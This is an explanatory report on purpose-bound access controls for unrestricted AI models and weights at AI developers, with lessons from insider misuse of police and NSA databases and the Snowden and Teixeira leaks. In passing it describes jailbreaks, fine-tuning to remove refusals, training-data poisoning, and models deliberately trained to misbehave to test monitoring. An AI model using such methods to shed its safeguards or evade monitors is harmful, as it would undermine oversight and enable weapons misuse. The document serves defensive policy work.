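# Purpose-bound access controls for dangerous AI capabilities inside AI developers

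## What is being guarded, and from whom

An organisation grants purpose-bound access for a named task, on terms that forbid any other use and let someone check afterwards whether the person kept to the task. This is useful to companies that develop advanced AI because some of their own people need to work with dangerous things, namely the files that make up the company's models and versions of those models that do not refuse dangerous requests. The controls guard against insiders, meaning employees, contractors or executives who already have legitimate access and could misuse it.

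A biosecurity evaluator at an AI developer has to find out how far a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the model must answer every virology question, including those a public version would decline. The evaluator logs in with a valid account, asks the questions and writes up the answers. Someone who wanted such a weapon would do nearly the same, with the same kind of account and quite possibly the same questions. The two differ in what they intend to do with the answers, which the developer can't determine from a login.

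### The model and its safeguards

A model of this sort is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that are learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it was guarding the weights because someone who stole them would have the model without the safeguards that surround it in normal service.

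Those safeguards come in two layers. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this training is weak on its own. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that many widely known "jailbreaks", or ways of phrasing a request to get around a refusal, work on most current models. The company therefore adds blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and stop dangerous exchanges as they happen. It limits them to a narrow class of weapons-related content because a wider filter would also block a lot of legitimate biology.

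An unrestricted model lacks at least one of these layers. The developer may train a version that does not refuse, often called "helpful-only", or run the normal model with its classifiers switched off. An exemption is a permission or setting that lets a user's traffic skip the classifiers. Customers as well as staff hold exemptions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of them and that a few hundred other users had them, in addition to a separate service for US government users with security clearances.

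Developers keep unrestricted, or "helpful-only", models mainly to measure what their models can do. When a model refuses a question, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or was trained not to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with a helpful-only model. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The twelve participants who used the helpful-only Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

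The company also ran its expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, on a helpful-only version. More than a dozen people took part, including virologists and immunologists. The median expert judged that the model would save a specialist meaningful time, and none gave it the highest rating. The legitimate users of an unrestricted model therefore include trial participants and invited specialists as well as the developer's own engineers.

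Safety research is the other main use. Anthropic has used helpful-only versions to test how well a model can evade safeguards, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic also trains models to misbehave deliberately to find out whether its monitoring catches them. A developer that deleted all such versions would remove the danger they pose, but it would also lose much of its knowledge of other dangers.

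### Prompting, fine-tuning and reading the weights

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to count separately how many people can send prompts to a model, how many can fine-tune it and how many can reach its weights. The separation is useful because an insider can do quite different things with each kind of access.

An insider who prompts the model can ask it questions or give it longer tasks, but the model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can record the exchange and close the account. If the model is unrestricted, the insider could ask for guidance on a weapon or have it look for flaws in somebody else's software. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would give a watchful developer many chances to notice. But the company says it is unsure about this, and that someone might draw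 up a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out with no further help.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. An insider could use it to remove the refusals from a normal model, and so get an unrestricted model without asking for one. They could also plant a hidden fault in a model that colleagues will rely on; Delaney and colleagues count poisoning training data among the ways to sabotage a company's research. In the fine-tuning products it sells, Anthropic filters the training examples for harmful content and automatically tests the resulting model. It turns these checks off in very few cases, and considers doing so only for low-risk work that involves company personnel. That may well be reasonable, but it means that the exceptions go to insiders.

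Reading the weights is the most serious of the three, because an insider who copies them can prompt and fine-tune the model with no logs, no classifiers and no account that the developer could close. Safeguards built into the model itself may not survive either. Anthropic had removed some dangerous material from its training data, but conceded that a capable thief could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning. It judged its weight security sufficient against most attackers, but excluded "sophisticated insiders" and state-backed attackers from that judgment.

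### Staff use the strongest models first

An AI developer's staff usually start using a new model some time before outsiders can. Anthropic released an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. For those six weeks, its staff had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before the internal release, the first time it had done so. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's systems, so it left open what staff might do with the model. Anthropic later gave a small number of partner organisations access under an agreement that includes a purpose limit, restricting their use to cybersecurity.

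The interval between first internal use and public launch varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to Delaney and colleagues, and the interval has probably been shorter for more recent models.

Some models may never be released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that companies would keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use only, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. They recommended that companies grade staff access by need. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model somewhat stronger than its best public one, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release. This gives the prediction limited support, because the company told the news site Axios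 that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

In a later Axios report, *AI employees sound alarm*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The debates were partly about whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly and keep them for internal use, and partly about whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how widely staff share the view. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

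That last remark seems right for access control. When a developer withholds a model from the public, its staff still have the model, and they may have it for years instead of weeks. Developers also don't always know how many people have internal access, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) shows.

### A permitted action for a forbidden purpose

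Ordinary access control checks whether a person is who they claim to be and whether they are authorized. These checks stop an outsider without an account, but an insider legitimately passes both. Suppose an evaluator asks a model a question on Tuesday for an assigned test, then uses the same account on Thursday to ask the same model the identical question for a private project. Misuse by an insider is a permitted action done for a forbidden purpose, so a system that checks only identity and permission cannot distinguish the two requests.

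One response is to vet people more carefully. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity, and vetting belongs under motive. They doubt that vetting is enough on its own, because insiders act for reasons ranging from personal grievances to work for a foreign state, and even excellent personnel security misses some insiders, especially foreign agents. Vetting also fails when someone else uses a vetted person's credentials. Anthropic lists the theft of an exempt customer's access key as one way an attacker could reach its models without the classifiers, since the system would treat the thief as a trusted user.

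Purpose-bound access controls limit the opportunity for misuse. They record what each person is supposed to be doing, which a login does not, so that a reviewer can compare it with what the person did. The comparison can provide evidence of misuse but seldom proof. For example, an evaluator assigned to test virology who starts asking about power stations would need to explain why. The comparison would not detect an evaluator who asks the assigned questions and takes the answers home.

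The control has six parts: admission, stated purpose, approval, logging, audit and sanction. The developer first decides who may use the capability at all. An admitted user then states a purpose for each use, and someone with authority must approve it before the use goes ahead. The developer logs what the user did, an auditor compares the log with the stated purpose, and a sanction follows if the two don't match.

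Intelligence agencies, police forces and hospitals run versions of these parts, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Need-to-know is the rule that even a trusted person sees only what their current duties require. A compartment is a body of information, or a capability, with its own list of admitted people. A query justification is the reason a user must record before or when making a search. Standing access is access that stays open whether or not a task requires it. Under two-party approval, an action goes ahead only if a second authorised person agrees. Hospitals cannot always wait for a second person, so they provide an emergency override ("break-the-glass"), which opens a blocked record at once but requires a reason and a later review. The audit log records who used what, when and for what stated reason. Audit sampling means checking a chosen share of the entries, because few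 organisations can read them all.

### Where the comparison with databases breaks down

These institutions learned most of what they know about misuse by insiders from databases. A database search only returns a record about a person, so a police officer who looks up an address must still go there. A model can do the work itself. A user who asks a model like Mythos Preview to find a way into a computer system may get the finished attack, after a long series of steps that the user never typed. A log of only the user's requests would leave out most of what happened, so the log must also record the model's steps.

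A search is also about someone, so if an officer looks up a former partner, an auditor can discover the connection and the partner can complain. A question about a virus points to nobody in particular, so the auditor lacks the most obvious clue, and there is no victim to raise the alarm until it is too late. The harm can also be hard to see in any single request. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to succeed in learning what they need through a series of seemingly harmless questions, because its classifiers limit such tactics. That reasoning does not apply to an insider whose traffic skips the classifiers.

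The higher the stakes, the less an organisation can leave to review after the event. A hospital that catches a snooping clerk a month later has failed one patient, and the punishment may deter the next clerk. If a developer discovers after a month that someone has used its model to prepare a biological attack, punishment may come too late to be of much use. For the worst cases, developers therefore have to rely more on admission and approval than a typical records system does.

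Auditors of model use have one advantage over auditors of database searches because their logs can be more detailed. If the developer keeps the log of a model session, it can include every question, every answer and every command the model ran, whereas the log of a database search may include little more than a name, a time and a few words of justification.

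## How police and intelligence staff misused their databases

Much of the public evidence about insiders who misuse legitimate access concerns police databases. Police officers in the United States can look up a driver's address and photograph, and can check a name against the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database of warrants, missing people and similar records. In 1993 congressional auditors called the NCIC "extremely vulnerable to misuse, particularly by individuals with authorized access", according to The Washington Times (2014). Later evidence comes from disciplinary files, a state audit that examined the searches themselves, and a letter in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) described the cases of deliberate misuse it had confirmed over a decade.

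### Counting disciplinary cases

The Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* (2016) used replies to records requests sent to all 50 states and about three dozen of the country's largest police departments. From 2013 to 2015, police staff who had misused databases were fired, resigned or were suspended more than 325 times. They received reprimands, counselling or other light penalties in more than 250 other instances, and in over 90 more the records mentioned discipline without specifying it.

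The reporters called their tally "unquestionably an undercount". Some departments sent nothing, and some states refused to answer or said they kept no comprehensive record. Florida reported about 400 violations of its driver database in 2014 and 2015 but left out the allegations and the punishments, so the reporters could not sort them by penalty. The FBI keeps no total, and local agencies do not have to report violations to it.

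A few errors may make the totals too high. Some officers were under investigation for several things at once, so they may have lost their jobs for reasons other than the database searches. The reporters also tried to leave out harmless cases, such as recruits who typed in their own names during training, but couldn't always identify them from the records. These errors are probably small compared with the undercount from missing states and departments.

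California requires police agencies to report misuse of the California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System (CLETS), the main network through which they get criminal histories and driver records, but for years many agencies ignored the requirement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the reports and pressed the state to enforce its rule. According to EFF's *The California Attorney General’s Office Says It’s Finally Taking Database Abuse Seriously*, about 53 per cent of agencies filed reports in 2017, and 98 per cent filed in 2018 after the state tightened its oversight. These more complete reports showed 143 violations during 2017.

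For 2023 the total was 7,275, about fifty times as many. EFF, which published the figures in 2025, traced 6,789 of them to one investigation at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. Staff there had used CLETS to check people who applied for permits to carry concealed guns, which the rules specifically forbid. They presumably thought of it as part of the job. Excluding those violations, agencies across the state reported 846 from 2019 to 2023. Even this number is rough, because San Francisco's police filed nothing for 2023 and EFF's *CLETS Misuse Data and Records 2019-2023* warns that many of the raw files contain errors. EFF suspects that police misuse licence-plate readers and face recognition at least as often, since those systems get less scrutiny.

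### Searches that looked wrong

Disciplinary files cover only people who were caught. Search records give a closer view of actual use, and Minnesota's legislative auditor examined them for *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013). The state's driver's licence website kept an audit trail of searches, and more than 11,000 law enforcement staff made about 3.8 million of them in fiscal year 2012. State investigations had already confirmed misuse by 88 of these staff. The auditors then looked for users who had searched for people with their own name or surname, or whose searches were disproportionately of one sex. More than half of all users met at least one of these criteria.

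News reports often repeated that figure, which is easy to misread. "Questionable" meant only that a user's searches fitted one of these patterns. Legitimate searches can fit them too, since an officer with a common surname will eventually stop someone who shares it, and an officer whose cases mostly involve men will mostly search for men. According to MPR News' *Auditor* (2013), Carrie Meyerhoff, who managed the evaluation, told lawmakers, "We did not follow up on these to confirm whether misuse was occurring." She wanted to know whether the problem went beyond a few people or a couple of agencies. The figure is also not an upper limit on misuse, because an officer who sold the addresses of strangers, both men and women, would fit neither pattern.

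Using a narrower test, the auditors classed 79 users as "very suspicious" and sent their names to the state for investigation. The Associated Press' *Auditor Says Minn. Police's Data Use Has Problems* gave the thresholds as more than 500 searches in a month, or at least 70 per cent of searches on one sex. Searches for well-known people also suggested misuse. In one month, 110 employees of 59 agencies looked up the same murder victim 158 times, according to the Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016). Some of those employees must have been working on the case, but it is unlikely that all 59 agencies were.

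There is also indirect evidence from Minnesota, where searches on the state's driver data website dropped steeply after the state warned local agencies about misuse in August 2011. According to the Star Tribune's *Audit finds common misuse of Minnesota driver data* (2013), the auditors thought that users might be correcting their own misuse, becoming reluctant to make even permitted searches, or both. A lawyer for a county that had settled a misuse lawsuit later complained of a "chilling effect" on legitimate police work. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the auditors had also thought this was possible.

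### Twelve cases at the NSA

The NSA intercepts communications to gather intelligence. In August 2013, during the controversy over Edward Snowden's leaks, Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency's inspector general about intentional misuse of its surveillance powers. In its reply, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003, two open investigations, and one further allegation under review.

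Some of these people searched communications the agency already held. Others "tasked" a telephone number, meaning they instructed the system to start collecting from it. The letter is unusually useful because it describes how nearly every case was discovered.

| Case | What the person did | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched his girlfriend's phone number | 2004 | He admitted it in 2011, before a polygraph test |
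| 2 | Tasked his girlfriend's phone for about a month | 2003 | He admitted it in 2005, during a polygraph test and interview |
| 3 | Tasked a number from her husband's phone and collected his calls | 2004 | She reported herself the same year |
| 4 | Tasked nine women's phone numbers and listened to calls | About 1998 to 2003 | A woman he was sleeping with voiced her suspicion in 2003 |
| 5 | Targeted three foreign women | 2001 to 2003 | His or her agency found out, by unknown means |
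| 6 | Opened the collected communications of two foreigners | Unknown | Polygraph test, in or before 2006 |
| 7 | Tasked the phones of her boyfriend and other foreigners | 2011 | She disclosed it the same year, during an inquiry into something else |
| 8 | Searched six email addresses of a former girlfriend | 2005 | Log audit, four days later |
| 9 | Searched his girlfriend's number many times | 2005 to 2006 | The agency's compliance office reported it in 2006 |
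| 10 | Searched for a target's relative in the United States | 2008 | Log audit, the same year |
| 11 | Searched his wife's communications | 2009 | Log audit, the same year |
| 12 | Searched a country's phone numbers to practise its language | 2009 | Log audit, the same year |

The agency learned of five of the twelve cases through the employee's admission or a polygraph test, and of a sixth through the woman's complaint. Log audits found another four. So half of the known cases depended on somebody speaking up, even though the agency logged searches and had staff to check the logs.

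When log audits caught misuse, they caught it quickly. The man in case 8 searched for his former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit at his site found the searches within the week. But audits caught none of the seven civilians posted abroad, except possibly in the unexplained case. All four cases caught by audits date from 2005 or later, so the audits may have improved over time, or they may have been better at some sites than others, but twelve cases are too few to tell.

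### Why they did it

Many of the cases involved current or former romantic partners. At least eight of the twelve NSA employees looked into a spouse, a lover or a former partner. The Associated Press found the same pattern among police. A town marshal in Colorado, whose girlfriend was involved with the driver of a white pickup, got his co-workers to check the plates of any white pickup they saw. Prosecutors said an Ohio sergeant who pleaded guilty to stalking his former girlfriend had also searched for her mother, men she had been close to and students in a course he taught.

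Plain curiosity may be even more common. In November 2019, the Crime and Corruption Commission in Queensland, Australia, held public hearings on seven agencies, including the police, the prison service and two hospital services. Witnesses from the agencies agreed that curiosity was by far the most common motive, according to the commission's report, *Operation Impala* (2020). The head of the prison service put some of it down to boredom. But these witnesses were managers, and an employee with a worse motive would also claim curiosity. A Miami-Dade sergeant who had looked up dozens of celebrities, politicians and fellow officers called it "just a lapse in judgment", according to a companion list of cases from the Associated Press (2016).

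Fewer of the recorded cases involved payment, but some of the sales continued for years. A dispatcher for the Michigan State Police sold personal information to attorneys from the late 1990s until 2008. Prosecutors in Georgia charged a former officer with taking $1,000 to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer.

Other staff searched databases as favours. Two married detectives in Queensland ran searches for the wife's brother-in-law, a private investigator, and the commission identified no direct benefit to them. Another Queensland officer looked up a woman's address and gave it to an old school friend. The friend was the woman's former partner, from whom she had been keeping her address secret. She told the commission the breach had imposed "a life sentence" on her and her children.

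Officers have also misused databases over grudges. In 2011 Donna Watts, a Florida state trooper, stopped a Miami officer for speeding. She later accused more than 88 officers from 25 agencies of looking up her details, and described prank calls and unfamiliar cars idling near her home.

Some staff misuse databases for work, which is a different problem from misuse for personal reasons. Examples include the Los Angeles gun permit checks and the NSA analyst who wanted to practise a language. Minnesota's auditors counted any use the law did not permit as misuse, even if the user meant no harm and gained nothing. Requiring staff to state a purpose would at least have exposed the Los Angeles searches, because they had no reason to hide what they were doing. It would do less against a jealous officer, who could enter a plausible but false purpose.

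Many of these people searched repeatedly. A Queensland prison administrator opened her son's records 62 times in five years to check "what he was doing". A Queensland police administrator looked up her boyfriend 24 times and his former girlfriend seven times in under four months. She also got a colleague to search for the boyfriend, and the Colorado marshal did much the same with his co-workers. In such cases, the log shows the name of someone with no visible connection to the person searched.

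Repeated misuse is probably less typical than these cases suggest, because people who made one improper search and stopped are mostly missing from the files. Someone who makes sixty improper searches has sixty chances of getting caught, and once investigators find one, they usually check the rest of the log.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Police agencies find some misuse in audits, some while investigating other misconduct, and more when the target of a search becomes suspicious. After a woman complained of harassment, a sheriff's office in Florida discovered that her former boyfriend, an officer, had looked up her and her new boyfriend. Carol Gibbs, who administered a database for the Illinois State Police, told the Associated Press that if officers at an agency made 10,000 searches in a month, she had no way to know which were improper unless someone complained.

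Complaints are an unreliable way to detect misuse, because people seldom know that anyone has looked them up. Queensland agencies had no general duty to tell them. A former county commissioner in Minnesota learned of repeated searches on herself, her husband and her daughter only by filing a records request. A court later rejected her lawsuit because she had not shown that the searches were improper.

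Minnesota's monthly review of the 50 heaviest users of its driver records missed John Hunt, an employee of the state's natural resources department. Hunt made about 19,000 searches over nearly five years, many of them off duty and about 90 per cent of them on women. He averaged over 300 searches a month, while the average user in fiscal year 2012 made about 30, but he never made the top 50. A note that someone left on a colleague's vehicle set off the investigation, according to the Star Tribune.

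Checking the log for the sex of the people looked up would very likely have identified Hunt within the first few months, but the state was only counting searches. By April 2014, the state had started random audits and adopted a tool that looks for unusual patterns, according to an update from the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor.

Discovery took from four days to many years. The NSA employee in case 1 kept quiet for seven years and came forward only because a polygraph was approaching. Three of the agency's twelve cases involved a polygraph, and an employer that didn't use one might never have learned of them.

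### Why the records don't give a rate

Techdirt's *Details Reveal NSA Track Record Of Flagrant Abuse* (2013) recalled that the public had heard of about one wilful violation a year before the details of the NSA cases came out. The agency confirmed twelve cases in a little under eleven years, which is about one a year, but the actual rate of misuse was higher if any went undetected.

The records include only cases that someone detected and the organisation then investigated and wrote down. Ten recorded cases could mean twenty actual ones if half are recorded, or a thousand if one in a hundred is. Nobody knows what share of cases is detected or recorded at the NSA or any of the police forces. The inspector general's letter also gives neither the number of people with access nor the number of searches they made, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse.

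Figures from a Queensland hospital service show how much the share of misuse that is detected can change. In 2015–16 Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service recorded 8 allegations that staff had breached patients' privacy. The next year it had software that flagged employees who opened the record of a patient with the same surname. Allegations rose to 198, and then to 1,655 in 2017–18, while the workforce grew by less than a tenth over the two years. It isn't plausible that misuse itself increased two-hundredfold. But the 1,655 allegations were not all proven. When the service gave the figures to the Crime and Corruption Commission, it had substantiated only 20, and the other 1,635 were still waiting for assessment or investigation.

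The Queensland police's main database logged every access, but the force did little auditing unless somebody complained. At the hearings the police commissioner accepted that one in 75 members of the force, or roughly 200 people, was misusing personal information on the database. That estimate presumably rests on cases the force already knew about, in which case the true share is higher.

The choice of denominator matters as much. California's police used CLETS about 2.8 million times a day in 2017, or around a billion times in the year, so its 143 violations come to one in every seven million uses. Minnesota's 88 confirmed misusers were one in every 125 people who used the website. The Associated Press was surely right that misuse was only "a tiny fraction" of the millions of daily queries, but this is not very reassuring, because an officer who looks up a former wife once among ten thousand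 traffic stops hardly affects the fraction. The share of people who misuse a system is more useful for deciding whom to admit to a dangerous one, since an organisation grants access to people, not to single searches.

Minnesota's auditors came closest to measuring a proper rate of misuse, in a much smaller database of shared crime reports. In fiscal year 2012, 62 people made 333 searches in it. Twelve of them, about one in five, had used it for work that the law did not allow, such as gun permit checks. None of the twelve was snooping for private reasons, and the rate comes from a single small system.

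Recorded cases probably misrepresent motives as well. Surname checks catch employees who look up relatives, complaints tend to come from suspicious former partners, and polygraph tests catch people willing to confess. An employee who quietly sells information about strangers triggers none of these, so such sales are probably undercounted. An insider who wanted to sell a model's weights or get help with a weapon would have more in common with that employee than with one who spies on a partner out of jealousy.

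## Need-to-know compartments

A Minnesota police officer with a login to the state's driver records could look up any driver, regardless of the case the officer was working on. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive secrets into compartments to avoid giving anyone such broad access. The United States publishes its rules for these compartments, and official investigators have described how the rules failed to stop Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira.

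### How someone gets in

A person needs a security clearance before they can be admitted to a compartment. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), a federal agency investigates the person's background and decides whether they are eligible to see secrets at a given level, usually Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The person must agree in writing that investigators may see their bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel if suspicion arises while they have access or in the three years afterwards. The agency must also keep the number of cleared people to the minimum its work requires.

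A security clearance alone does not entitle a person to see any particular information. Someone who already holds the information must first decide that the person needs it for a lawful government task. The holder must also confirm the person's clearance and challenge any request that seems poorly justified. This makes the holder the gatekeeper, which suited a time when secrets were on paper and someone had to hand them over.

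Compartments add a further barrier. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI) in *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) as intelligence about sources, methods or analysis that agencies must keep inside formal access systems. A later ODNI directive, *Controlled Access Programs*, divides control systems into compartments, and compartments into sub-compartments. Unless a statute requires a compartment, the director or principal deputy may create one only after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary clearance rules would not protect it.

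The agency briefs each newcomer on the compartment, a step known as indoctrination, and the newcomer signs a nondisclosure agreement. From then on they must report suspicious contacts with foreigners and get approval for most private travel abroad. The agency enters their name in a central database called Scattered Castles, which other agencies use to verify who has access to what. Anyone with a clearance and a justified need can normally join, but the director may fix the number of places or limit entry to particular people or posts.

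The agency must end a person's access when they no longer need it. If someone joins for a single project, the agency must set an expiry date or event at the start and limit them to information about that project. ODNI also reviews every compartment at least once a year and closes those it does not revalidate. Removing people is probably the easiest step to forget, because unused access doesn't inconvenience anyone.

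### The rule a computer applies

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, turned this system into mathematics for military computers whose users held different clearances. In their model every person and every item has a label, made up of a level and a set of compartments. A person may read an item only if

level(person) ≥ level(item) and compartments(item) ⊆ compartments(person).

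The symbol ⊆ means that every compartment on the item's label also appears on the person's. Suppose an agency has two compartments, HARBOUR and ORCHARD. Ana has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to HARBOUR. Ben has only a Secret clearance but belongs to both.

| Item | Label | Can Ana read it? | Can Ben read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping report | Secret, {HARBOUR} | Yes | Yes |
| Informant's file | Top Secret, {HARBOUR} | Yes | No, his level is too low |
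| Joint assessment | Secret, {HARBOUR, ORCHARD} | No, she is not in ORCHARD | Yes |

Ana's higher clearance doesn't let her read the joint assessment, nor does Ben's extra compartment let him read the informant's file. Bell and LaPadula also restricted writing, so a program that is reading the informant's file can't copy it into the shipping report, where Ben could see it. This restriction only covers copying inside the computer, so Ana could still write the informant's name on a piece of paper.

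Suppose Ana opens the shipping report on Monday for her assigned work, and again on Tuesday because her brother is thinking of buying one of the ships. The reading rule depends only on the two levels and the two sets of compartments, which are the same on both days, so the computer has to give the same answer. Bell and LaPadula's model also includes a table of individual permissions. An agency could use it to block Ana from the report altogether, but the table has no field for her reason either.

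The executive order does take purpose into account at admission, when the holder must judge whether the newcomer needs the information for a government task. After that, the label records only that Ana was admitted. An agency could create a new compartment for every task, so that membership showed more about what each person was working on. But this would make combined information harder to share, because a report that draws on two compartments normally carries both labels. If HARBOUR and ORCHARD have 100 members each and only ten people belong to both, at most ten people can read a joint assessment.

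### The administrator

In 2012, Edward Snowden was a contract systems administrator at the NSA's centre in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, the NSA's own and one that the intelligence agencies share. He began downloading in bulk in July 2012, and the press started publishing some of the documents in June 2013.

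Snowden could open many of the files he took without bypassing any access controls. Officials told NPR (2013) that the leaked documents had been in a shared area of the NSA's intranet, where analysts could read and discuss them. Anyone with a Top Secret SCI clearance could get in. Lonny Anderson, the NSA's head of computer networks, said that this clearance, more than his job as an administrator, had given Snowden "the lion's share" of what he took, according to SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it*. Under the formal rule, the NSA had given the documents a label that a very large number of people could satisfy.

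The job did make copying easier, because Snowden administered the file-sharing software, NPR's Tom Gjelten reported. He used "scraping" tools, which download long lists of pages automatically and which the NSA kept on its networks for administrators. The committee found that he then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. An administrator can cross compartments in this way because Bell and LaPadula's rule works only if the computer applies it to everyone, and people who maintain the servers can often reach the files without going through that check.

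Snowden also asked several colleagues for their login credentials so that he could open material they could access but he couldn't. The computer may have applied the rule correctly, but to the wrong person. One of the colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

Snowden did some of the searching for personal reasons. He looked through the drives of people involved in filling a job he had applied for, and he found an NSA entrance test, with its answers, among the documents he had taken. He passed the test. Nobody stopped the downloads, partly because his job involved moving large amounts of data. When a fellow administrator asked why his personal drive was so full, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

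A central access record is of limited use if agencies check it only once. The NSA checked Snowden's entry in the Scattered Castles database on 31 March 2009, found nothing against him and approved him a week later. New information about him was then added, but the NSA did not learn of it because it had already done its check. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its own information because of what it found in the database. The details are redacted in the published review.

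The committee was hostile to Snowden. A critic writing for Common Dreams (2016) called its summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. Its staff did not interview Snowden, and they learned what his co-workers had said from officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The committee's account of his methods rests largely on the NSA's technical reconstruction, so it is more reliable than the account of his character. The figure of 1.5 million documents is the agencies' assessment of what he removed. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of them, or fewer than 1,500 documents.

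After the leaks, the NSA put the shared files under two-person control, as Dawn's *NSA says Snowden took documents from internal website* reported. In August 2016, more than three years after the first stories appeared, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges.

### The technician who read the intelligence

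Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit. He had a Top Secret SCI clearance and an account on the shared top-secret network so that he could keep it running. The FBI believes he began posting classified information on the chat platform Discord around February 2022. At first he retyped it, and from about January 2023 he posted photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

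Teixeira's job required access to the network but not to the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that many people no longer kept this distinction in mind. Some thought that a clearance and an account allowed them to read anything they could find. The unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general called this improper because the briefings contained more classified detail than the technicians needed and made it harder to question what any of them was reading.

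Teixeira had many opportunities to take documents. On some nights his three-person crew was alone in the secure building, where their job was mainly to monitor the air conditioning and answer the phones. They could print large numbers of documents without anyone noticing.

His colleagues noticed what he was reading. In July or August 2022, one of them saw him looking at intelligence and someone told his supervisor, but nobody made a written record. On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying something onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it and to stop research he had no need for, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he had destroyed it. On 25 October, he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that people there suspected he was using top-secret material, and he was again ordered to stop. On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

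The unit wrote memos about the last three incidents, but at first did not tell the proper security officials about any of them. After the January sighting, it gave those officials a "substantially minimized version" without the memos. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people had understood their duty to report and deliberately did not. Some members of the unit had worried that security officials might "overreact". The Air Force later disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Defense One (2023).

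The inspector general thought proper reporting could have shortened the leak by several months. That seems right, since nearly seven months passed between the sticky note and the arrest. Proper reporting would not have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had apparently been posting for about five months before anyone is known to have seen him reading intelligence.

The computer let Teixeira read whatever his clearance allowed, so need-to-know was a rule that people had to enforce. The inspector general similarly said that the 1995 order relies on the person who hands over a secret to judge whether the recipient needs it, which is no longer sufficient when so much is available on a network. Teixeira could read secrets without anyone handing them to him. Some newer standards also forbid people to *acquire* SCI that their duties do not require, but the guidance was inconsistent and many people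 did not understand it.

### The case for sharing

Before either leak, the main complaint about need-to-know was that it restricted information sharing too much. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report criticised "excessive compartmentation of information among agencies" and blamed much of it on incentives. Officials risked punishment, even prosecution, for wrongly sharing a secret but nothing for wrongly withholding one, and no one in particular bore the long-term harm of keeping too much secret.

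The Commission's deeper objection was that need-to-know assumes an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, as the Center for American Progress' *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy* explained. An investigator following a suspect may not know that another agency has the missing detail, and that agency may not know that the investigator exists. The Commission wanted agencies to separate the content of a report from its sources and methods so that more people could read the content. It also called for an information network shared across agencies.

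The same year, Congress passed an intelligence reform law that created the post of director of national intelligence and required agencies to share information about terrorism more effectively, according to the Center for Public Integrity. As a compromise, ODNI's current rules require agencies to keep the number of compartments to a minimum and generally to make compartmented information "discoverable", which means that suitable staff elsewhere can learn that it exists even if they cannot open it. This partly answers the Commission's objection, because the person who needs the information can ask for it and the holder no longer has to guess who that might be.

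Sharing increased the damage one insider could do. The NSA had put its documents in a common area so that analysts could work together, and the officials who spoke to NPR regretted how many people could open them. If each analyst had been able to open only the files for their own work, Snowden could not have taken so much with his clearance alone.

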